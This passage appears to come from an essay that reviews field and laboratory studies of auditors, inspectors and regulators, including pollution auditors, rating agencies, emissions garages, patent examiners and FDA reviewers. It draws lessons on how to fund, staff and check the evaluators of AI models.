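*Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, a 2004 laboratory experiment by Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike, isolated one part of such a reform, the choice of auditor. Participants traded in a simulated market in which a manager sold assets and an auditor reported on them. When the power to hire and fire auditors moved from managers to investors, auditors violated their independence significantly less often. This supports the idea that who chooses the auditor matters even without back-checks or a bonus. But the investors in such a market want accurate reports and, unlike the public in AI evaluation, soon learn whether the reports were right.

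Changing who chooses and pays auditors would not be enough if they became biased without realising it. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested for this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). They asked participants to estimate a company's value, some on behalf of the buyer and some on behalf of the seller. Participants' estimates favoured their own side. The bias also appeared in private estimates for which participants had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed what they were saying.

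Bazerman and other colleagues had argued earlier that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest form of this view, since the same firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed, even though they still spent time with the plants. But an auditor who invents a pollution reading knows that it is false. Judgements in AI evaluation, such as whether a model that almost completed a dangerous task would have succeeded with a better scaffold, leave more room for self-deception. The threat of punishment would do less to correct an error that the evaluator had not noticed.

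Unintended bias could also affect a salaried examiner. An official who has spent months negotiating access with a developer may come to see the results as the developer does. For both kinds of examiner, it might help to have a second person interpret the transcripts without knowing which company made the model.

### Back-checks when nobody knows the answer

Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second team could repeat the measurement. A chimney emits a certain amount of soot on a given day, so two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some AI results can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 40% of a fixed set of tasks, a second evaluator with the same model, scaffold and budget can rerun the tasks and should get a figure close to 40%.

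When evaluators search a model for unknown capabilities, a back-check can expose a bad examination more easily than it can confirm a good one. If a second evaluator finds a danger that the first missed, the public learns that the first search was incomplete. If the second also finds nothing, both may have been thorough or both may have missed the same thing.

Another difficulty is that an auditor that does few audits is less likely to be back-checked. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an audit firm that invented its readings at ten plants would face an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that examined three models a year would face only a 49% chance. To raise that to 89%, the back-checker would have to repeat about half of the evaluations.

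Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes what the supervisor is supposed to be watching and sees whether the supervisor reports the change. They considered this unnecessary for pollution because emissions naturally vary so much that an auditor who invents a reading is unlikely to match the back-check. Whether a model has a dangerous capability doesn't vary like this from day to day, so the idea may be more useful for AI. One application would be to plant known flaws in models and compare how well evaluators find them. This would provide the kind of checkable answer that pollution auditors already have, though only for the kinds of flaws that somebody has thought to plant.

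### Inspectors who choose their targets

The Gujarat regulator also has its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that the same researchers ran on the inspectors' work at about the same time. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

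The extra visits probably achieved so little because they went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose for itself. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on these estimates, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure depends on the assumptions of their model, but the finding that random inspections caught fewer extreme violators was observed directly.

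This is evidence that officials can use discretion well. A rule meant to prevent capture by taking away the regulator's choice of targets would have wasted much of what its staff knew. An AI institute also has to choose which models, and which abilities, to examine at length. Suppose it has time to examine ten of a hundred model versions closely, and ten of the hundred have a serious flaw. A random selection would include one flawed version on average. If its staff's hunches tripled the chance that each version they picked was flawed, their selection would include about three.

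The regulator's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random inspections can also help by revealing problems the regulator did not suspect. An institute that chose all its own targets would never learn about dangers in the models it considered safe. It might choose most targets at its discretion and a small share at random to test its judgement. Back-checks of auditors should be mostly random because an auditor who could predict them would be careful only when expecting one.

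The two experiments do not show that private auditors work better than government inspectors, because they tested different changes. The audit reform gave private auditors new incentives and reduced pollution. The other experiment, which barely reduced pollution, gave government inspectors more visits to make and less say over where to go. The researchers did not offer inspectors an accuracy bonus or report how often the inspectors' readings were false. A fair comparison would have applied the same back-checks to both groups.

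### Government auditors on Indonesian roads

A larger experiment tested whether government auditors could reduce theft in a country where they might themselves be corrupt. It covered 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to resurface a dirt road with a public grant. The central government's development audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials told 283 of the villages that an audit was certain (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*).

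Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with his own estimate of what the road had cost. To make the estimate, his engineers dug ten holes in every road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his survey staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel disappears even when builders are honest, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure this loss.

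In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is borderline significant (p = 0.058). It is larger, at 9.1 points, and statistically stronger when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. The exact percentages depend on his allowance for lost material, but the difference between the two groups depends on it less.

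The villages responded mainly to the prospect of an audit. Auditors visited a few of them during construction, but those villages did not differ significantly from the ones that knew only that auditors would come later. Olken's engineers had also finished measuring before the final audits. The fall in theft therefore shows that people expected the auditors to matter, but not how thorough the auditors were.

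A separate comparison provides better evidence of the auditors' thoroughness. The auditors and Olken's engineers filled out the same checklist for each project without sharing their results, and their scores were positively correlated. Villages whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better with the auditors had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. However, the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relationship with missing money.

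The auditors recorded at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings were about procedure and paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept their daily ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for obtaining bids. Olken concludes that such evidence was usually too circumstantial for a prosecution, which may help explain why almost a fifth of the money went missing even where an audit was certain. A government examiner of AI could also list many missing documents and late forms while learning little about what a model can do. The multitask theory would predict this if superiors rewarded the number of findings.

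The audits may also have shifted some of the misconduct into hiring. Project officials gave more jobs to members of their own families when they expected an audit, perhaps because the auditors did not check who was working on the road. Olken notes that this may have an innocent explanation, such as relatives being more reliable workers. Similarly, a developer that knew which dangers an evaluator would test for could concentrate its safety work on those and neglect the rest.

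The effect of an audit also depended on what followed it. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Expected audits reduced missing spending most where the village head would face an election within two years. Olken estimates that they reduced it to about 6% in those villages. This supports giving a government institute the power to publish its findings, at least where someone who controls the audited behaviour would suffer from a bad report.

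Olken also tested supervision by ordinary villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but missing spending did not fall significantly overall. It fell for wages, where villagers could tell whether they had received their own pay, but not for materials, where checking the depth of the gravel would have taken effort that mostly benefited others. Users of AI models would likewise have little personal reason to search for a dangerous capability, even if they had the means.

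### Bonuses, autonomy and higher pay for officials

Unlike these experiments, the one that Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken reported in *Tax Farming Redux* (2016) changed how a government pays its examiners, in this case tax officials. They randomly assigned 482 property-tax units in Punjab, Pakistan, to one of three bonus schemes or to ordinary pay. After two years, revenue was about 9.4 log points (roughly 10%) higher in the units with bonuses. The simplest scheme, which rewarded only revenue, raised it most and did little harm to taxpayers' satisfaction or the accuracy of assessments.

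Officials on public salaries can therefore respond strongly to a bonus when the result is as easy to measure as tax revenue. But most of the added revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax and reported paying higher bribes. A collector with a bonus had more to gain from a full assessment, so he could demand a larger bribe to forgo it. An AI examiner who earned a bonus for each reported danger could gain similar leverage over a developer. If the examiner were corruptible, the bonus might increase the bribe for staying silent more than it increased the number of honest reports.

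Greater autonomy may improve some officials' work more than bonuses do. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) compared the two among 600 officials in Punjab who bought supplies for government offices. Giving these officials more autonomy from the people who monitored their spending reduced the prices they paid by 9% without lowering quality. Bonuses had little effect on average. Autonomy helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals, while bonuses reduced prices only where the monitor did not.

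An AI institute whose staff must wait weeks for permission to rent computing power or try a new scaffold might therefore gain more from letting them make those decisions than from offering them a bonus. A bonus can't help people who aren't free to do the work it rewards. This experiment also comes closest to testing improvement, since officials with more freedom found cheaper ways to buy the same things. But finding a better price for printer paper is very different from inventing a new test. The researchers could also compare prices for similar goods across offices, while there is no similar measure of a new evaluation's quality.

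Higher salaries could also improve an institute by changing who applies. Under Prendergast's theory, better pay might instead attract people who care mainly about money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this during a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). Randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos, while the rest advertised 3,750. The higher salary attracted applicants who had higher intelligence test scores and previous earnings, and who were no less inclined towards public service. People offered the higher salary were also more likely to accept the job.

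The study measured who applied for the jobs and who accepted them, and higher scores do not guarantee more careful work. The jobs also differed greatly from AI research, where companies may offer several times a public salary and raising that salary by a third might not change many people's minds. But the result weakens the argument that a government institute must keep salaries low to attract dedicated staff.

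## Field data on auditors paid by the firms they check

Bond issuers, car owners and factories have long paid the private firms that check them. Researchers have measured how these auditors' reports changed when a different party paid, when more auditors competed for the work, or when a public body supervised them. Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody assigned these changes at random, so other factors may explain part of the results. But the data cover far more auditors, and most did not know anyone would study their work.

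### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies once earned their money by selling ratings to investors, but investors could pass the ratings on to people who had not paid. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, mention that agencies began charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying spread. An AI evaluator that tried to sell its reports to the public would also have trouble stopping buyers from sharing them.

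Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while different parties paid them. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period to test whether payment by issuers raises ratings, looking at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

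Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a recession or a general change in bond quality can't easily explain the result. The comparison assumes that Moody's own standards stayed the same. The best evidence for a conflict of interest is that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. S&P had more to gain from pleasing issuers who were expected to pay higher fees, and issuers with lower credit quality had more to gain from a generous rating.

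However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares the agencies before and after both switches and finds that those paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. When they rated a company higher than agencies paid by investors did, the company tended to be more profitable later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. Becker and Milbourn likewise note that agencies take a company's private information into account only if the company pays them.

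Both explanations could be partly true. Ratings that rise only where the fee is large look like favours, but an agency might also do more research for a large fee. The difference matters for AI evaluation because, if ratings improved when issuers paid because those issuers also shared more information, a law that gave evaluators access to models could provide the same benefit without the conflict of interest.

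### A third rating agency

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition.

A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-step upgrade by Moody's and S&P, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself in other years and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. As Fitch's share grew, ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

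S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These ratios are probably imprecise, because defaults followed only about 1% of the 18,651 observations, or fewer than 200.

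The conclusion is most open to doubt because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to how much an industry borrowed or how profitable it was. Ordinary accounting figures also predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded, which suggests that it had not expanded where defaults were hard to predict. Shopping for favourable ratings is also an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

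Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved characteristics of industries. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for permanent differences between industries, so the dispute is presumably about conditions that changed over time. It is therefore unsettled whether competition inflated corporate bond ratings.

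There is also evidence that reputation can keep rating agencies honest. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best when competition is modest, because agencies then have more future profits to protect.

Competition has had better effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn mention that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. Competition also seems to improve the work of equity analysts. They are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice on which shares to buy, and their short-term predictions soon turn out right or wrong, whereas a rated bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. Competition between AI evaluators would be more like competition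 between rating agencies if developers paid for the evaluations and mistakes took years to emerge.

### Cars that should have failed

Many American states require regular emissions tests and license private garages to carry them out. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that inspectors in California generally helped cars pass, even though a garage can earn money by repairing a car that fails.

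His comparison used about 2,500 roadside inspections a year, in which state officials tested randomly chosen cars and drivers faced no penalty if their car failed. According to the summary of the earlier results in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), the actions of private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%, which means they passed about half of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

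Owners preparing their cars for the official test might explain some of this difference. In one exception, however, newer cars were no less likely to fail at new-car dealers than at the roadside. A warranty would often have covered their repairs, which suggests that inspectors were lenient mainly when a failure would cost the owner money.

Vehicle inspection garages profited from leniency. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month would reduce a garage's monthly profit from inspections by an average of $46.71. According to *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, drivers behaved as though they judged a garage on the results of two or three inspections.

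DeAngelo expected concern for reputation to make auditors strict, but drivers in the Californian market wanted lenient garages and could tell after a few visits whether a garage was lenient. An AI evaluator could face the same incentive to be lenient if developers told each other which evaluators were easy to work with while the public saw only a few final reports.

Cars failed much more often at chain stores than at independent garages, and more often at garages that employed more inspectors. Hubbard attributes this to how much each inspector gains from a returning customer. The inspector at a one-person garage gets the full benefit, but at a large garage most of it goes to other people. DeAngelo also expected large auditors to be more independent, but on the grounds that they have more other clients to lose.

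### Competition between New York garages

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, asked whether more competition makes garages more lenient. They analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. About 93% of cars passed.

The test read the car's computer, which records faults in the emissions system. A mechanic could erase the record, but some of the computer's self-checks would then show as incomplete until someone had driven the car for a while. Cheating was easier with cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which could pass with two incomplete checks, than with newer cars, which could have only one.

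The table shows how much one more competitor within 0.2 miles changed the pass rate, after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per competitor |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 percentage points |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | no clear change |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
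| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |

The average effect is small, about one in a hundred of the cars that fail, but it appears where cheating is easy and where a garage has the most to gain from it. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to change garages when there were competitors nearby, so garages had less reason to help them. New garages needed customers, and most closed within two years. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

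The main threat to this study is that the reasons garages cluster in some places may also affect the cars they test. The comparison between older and newer cars reduces this concern, because a difference between neighbourhoods could explain the results only if it affected cars built in 2000 but not those built in 2001. However, Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, so they could only infer leniency from the pattern of passes.

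The first competitor seemed to have the largest effect, about three times the average for an additional one. If AI evaluation worked the same way, a developer that could choose between two evaluators would already have much of the bargaining power it would have with five.

The inspectors had little to gain from leniency, because garages paid almost all of them by the hour. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new employer. They conclude that leniency is mainly the garage's decision. A private AI evaluator might also pay its staff fixed salaries, but this would not protect their work from managers worried about losing a client.

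Stricter standards may not help much if the same garages apply them. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. Immediately after the change, more than half of the cars that should have been newly at risk of failing passed. Pierce and Snyder also found a sudden drop in the number of cars just over the legal limit, much as the Gujarat auditors reported many readings just under it.

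### Factory audits

Large companies often require suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions, and hire auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) summarises an analysis of nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when they had less training or experience, when they had visited the same supplier before, and when the team was all male.

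Nobody repeated these audits to check for missed violations, so the data show what auditors reported but not how accurate they were. A buyer might pay for an audit because it already suspected a problem. Auditing firms might also send their best-trained staff to the worst factories, and a supplier might have fixed its problems by the second visit. Any of these would produce some of the same pattern even if the auditors were neither lenient nor careless.

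If the results do reflect the auditors' work, they suggest that general experience helps but familiarity with a particular client does not. This strengthens the case for rotating individual evaluators between developers, even though rotation can lead to a loss of knowledge. The training results are encouraging for private auditors, because a firm can train its staff without changing who pays it. A government institute could do the same.

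In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review research on auditors of accounts, legal compliance and factories. They report that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a longstanding relationship with the company or could sell it other services. An AI evaluator that also sold security products to developers could lose those sales as well as the evaluation fee.

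Independence from the buyer can also be a disadvantage. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. A brand can supervise its employees more closely than it can supervise an outside firm, and those employees don't depend on the factories for future work. The choice between an institute's staff and a contractor is similar, but only if the government wants to find problems as much as the brand did. A brand that preferred not to know about its suppliers' problems might get poor work from its own employees too.

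### Public inspection of accounting firms

Accounting is the best-known case of a government letting companies pay their own auditors but supervising those auditors. After Enron's collapse and other accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. American companies still pay their auditors, but the board's inspectors review a selection of each accounting firm's audits. Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on this arrangement.

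Some foreign governments did not let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors on their territory. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

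Countries that refuse inspections may differ from others in the quality of their companies or courts, but Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began. A more persistent problem is that auditors who expect an inspection might add warnings to protect themselves, some of them unnecessary, so a warning does not prove careful work. The evidence on profits is less open to this objection, but it is also indirect, because researchers infer manipulation from patterns in the accounts.

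Supervision also changed who worked as an auditor. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the law that created the board. Those who left tended to be of lower quality than those who stayed, whereas Bova and colleagues had worried that penalties might drive good auditors away. Hundreds of other accounting firms could take over their clients, but if a similar law led two or three AI evaluators to close, the remaining ones might not have the staff to replace them.

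Inspections work less well if auditors know which files the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly through former board employees whom KPMG had hired. Staff then reviewed and revised the files. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI institute that repeated a sample of private evaluations would face a similar risk whenever its staff left for the firms they had checked.

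Supervision has had some effect on other auditors as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments' debts, finds that regulatory pressure on agencies weakens any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. But frequent checks may not be enough. According to Bennett and colleagues, New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010. These audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Garages with more competitors still passed more cars during the same period. They might have passed even more without the audits, but the study can't show this because the state audited garages everywhere.

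### Who introduced better tests

None of these studies measures whether auditors improved their methods. Researchers counted passes, violations and warnings, or compared ratings with later defaults. The closest evidence is that ratings became more accurate after issuers began to pay, but this seems to reflect better access to information, which an agency can gain without improving its analysis. The factory data show that trained auditors report more violations, but not whether any auditing firm invested more in training because of how it was paid.

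Emissions testing shows that a better test can make it safer to rely on contractors. The older test measured the gases from a car's tailpipe, and a mechanic could pass even a very dirty car by testing a cleaner one in its place. The computer-based test that New York introduced in 2004 was faster and cheaper, could detect faults before they became severe, and was harder to manipulate. Regulators told Bennett and colleagues that adopting the computer-based test was one of the main conditions the federal government set for letting Missouri hand testing over to private garages.

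Governments required this improvement, and some garages found new ways around it. In Atlanta, inspectors passed 1,400 defective vehicles in five months by plugging the testing equipment into a healthy car of the same model. According to the theory of contracting out, a contractor has little reason to develop better tests for a buyer who doesn't want them. The history of emissions testing fits this theory but is weak evidence for it, because garages had to follow a prescribed procedure and few could have designed a better one. AI evaluators design many of their own tests, so they have more opportunity to improve them and more freedom to choose tests their clients prefer.

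## Field data on salaried government examiners

Patent applicants, drug companies and banks in the United States can't cut a government examiner's pay by taking their business elsewhere. A salary therefore removes the dependence on a single client's fee that made private garages and rating agencies lenient. But salaried examiners still work to timetables, their agencies still need money, and many examiners will later want jobs in the industries they examine. Researchers have found that each of these pressures can affect examiners' decisions.

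### Less time for each patent

A patent gives an inventor the temporary right to stop others from using an invention. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office searches earlier patents and publications and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes an application is valid, so the examiner must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. An examiner who stops searching early therefore tends to reach the result the applicant wants, just as an AI evaluator who stops testing early tends to reach the result the developer wants.

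Examiners' pay depends little on their output, since the bonus for higher output typically adds no more than 10% to base pay. The office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on each application and reduces it by 10 to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these promotions to study what examiners do when they have less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received easier ones.

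The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also shows how much more often, across all fields, the same examiner granted patents in later grades than in GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Change after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
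| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Even the lower estimate for GS-14 amounts to about one extra patent for every nine applications. Promoted examiners also found a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents, and relied less on obviousness rejections, which take the most time because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted by promoted examiners, which suggests that the additional patents were less valuable.

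Another possible explanation is looser supervision. The last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their decisions alone, and supervisors may informally relax before that. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were shirking would have no reason to cut back most on obviousness rejections. This is not very convincing, since a lazy examiner might drop the most laborious task first. Their better argument is that grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed in the same grade. Looser supervision could explain this only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually became stricter.

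Nobody re-examined these patents to see which were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly, and on that assumption the effect is large. They estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their estimate that doubling examination times would lower it by 19 points.

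The rules for bonuses stayed the same, so the promotions did not give examiners a stronger financial reason to grant patents. A target for the number of applications can therefore reduce thoroughness much as a fee for each application can. An AI institute whose managers counted completed evaluations could have this problem even if it paid no bonuses.

### Deadlines for new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that it approved drugs too slowly. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later reduced to ten, for most others.

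*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a drug in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, there was no such peak at six months.

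Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to some failures being more visible than others. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency would soon face consequences for it, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. This explanation is close to Prendergast's theory that officials try to avoid complaints, although here the pressure reached the reviewers through Congress and the agency's budget.

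The evidence on whether the deadlines made drugs less safe is disputed. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The agency said it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, as CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports.

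Carpenter later admitted omitting four or five warnings, but said that the agency's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives his revised figures. About 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (15%) later had serious problems, compared with about 11 of the 226 others (5%). If four of those 13 drugs were counted by mistake, the 15% would fall to 10% and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

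The 2012 study covered a longer period and 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline would. The withdrawal estimate is probably less precise because withdrawals are rarer than warnings.

The difficulty of the drugs seems unlikely to explain this result. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline, but the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which should be the most difficult of all. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for the disease and the novelty of the drug, and a separate comparison with drugs approved at the same stage before deadlines existed supports their result. They suggest that the damage occurs late in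 the review, when officials should be working out warnings and plans for managing risks. They acknowledge that the deadlines may do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

Officials also seem to rush before deadlines that nobody has set. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Cohen and colleagues report that drugs approved at these times were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially when the approval was most rushed. The agencies had no explicit quotas or financial incentives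 that could account for the pattern, so officials may simply have wanted to finish pending work.

For AI evaluators, the obvious deadline is a model's planned release date, which the developer sets. Extra examiners would help only if they received the model early enough to test it before release. Evaluators could also keep testing after release and publish corrections, much as the drug regulator adds warnings to drugs already on sale.

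### Agencies that live on fees

Wasserman testified to the US Senate that the patent office's examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. To make up the difference, the office relies heavily on fees that it collects only on patents it grants, both at the time of the grant and at renewal. The office therefore has a financial incentive to grant more patents when its revenue falls short. Individual examiners earn nothing extra for granting a patent, but the officials who set their hours and supervise their work are responsible for the budget.

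The FDA's fees create a different incentive, to review drugs quickly, because the agency could lose fee money if it misses too many deadlines. A refusal does not cost it the application fee, which a company pays whether or not its drug is approved. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News.

The effect of industry funding therefore depends on what triggers the payment. In The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, Frakes and Wasserman propose restructuring patent fees so that the office is less likely to run short of money and gains less from granting patents when it does. For an AI institute, a levy on all large developers would be safer than a fee for each approved model, particularly if developers had to pay whether or not they cooperated.

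Even a compulsory levy might cause problems if one company paid much more than the others. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2018), Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied this in American banking, where larger banks pay their supervisors higher fees. They used kinks in the fee schedules, the sizes at which the fee rate suddenly changes, because banks on either side of a kink should be similar in other respects. They found that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees.

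This kind of design is most informative about banks close to the kinks, and the largest banks may be different. American banks can also change supervisors by switching between a state and a national charter, so a strict supervisor risks losing those banks' fees. An AI developer can't switch national institutes in the same way, but if testing is voluntary, it can withhold its next model from testing.

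### Two supervisors for the same bank

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two groups apply the same rules to the same bank. Because the law fixes the rotation, neither the bank nor the supervisors can choose who examines it next. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

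Both groups were public employees, so public versus private employment can't explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it mainly to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. A state official may worry more that a strict rating will reduce lending to local businesses.

A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate, but the states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts also had more bank failures, which suggests that the leniency was harmful. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank, because states differ in other ways that affect bank failures.

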